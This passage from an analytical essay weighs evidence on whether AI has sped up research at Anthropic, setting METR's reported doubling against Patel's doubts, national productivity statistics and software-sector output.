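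Patel draws a stronger conclusion from the same facts. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give AI that ability, which people have failed to do for most of a century. This is a reasonable doubt about full automation, but the acceleration that METR describes is a doubling of Anthropic's pace, with people still in charge. A tool can help engineers finish their experiments sooner without learning like a child. The spreadsheet exercises that AI companies pay for also don't show that the companies have given up on automating research. Customers will pay for a model that can use a spreadsheet, and the companies need the money for chips.

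National productivity data could not have revealed a doubling this recent in any case. If Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast from October 2025, a year later they were about 11 months ahead of where the old pace would have taken them. Suppose AI added 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth in that year and would have added only 0.2 with the older models, a difference of 0.1 points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics changed the level of productivity by more than that, nearly 0.2%, when it revised its annualized growth figure for a single quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. An observer who saw only the national data could not tell whether AI research had sped up, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

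Software companies are a much better test than the whole economy. Their engineers do work very similar to that of engineers at AI companies, use released versions of the same models, and don't need a regulator's approval to ship a new feature. If AI makes Anthropic's engineers several times as productive, it should make other programmers noticeably more productive too. The 13.7% rise in the information sector is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence because the sector also includes data centres and broadcasters. Statisticians would need to look at software publishers alone and adjust for falling prices, which Soto and colleagues note can distort measured output in services. If those firms still showed no clear gain by 2028, slow adoption by hospitals and insurers could not explain it, and the large gains that AI companies report for their own engineers would be much harder to believe.
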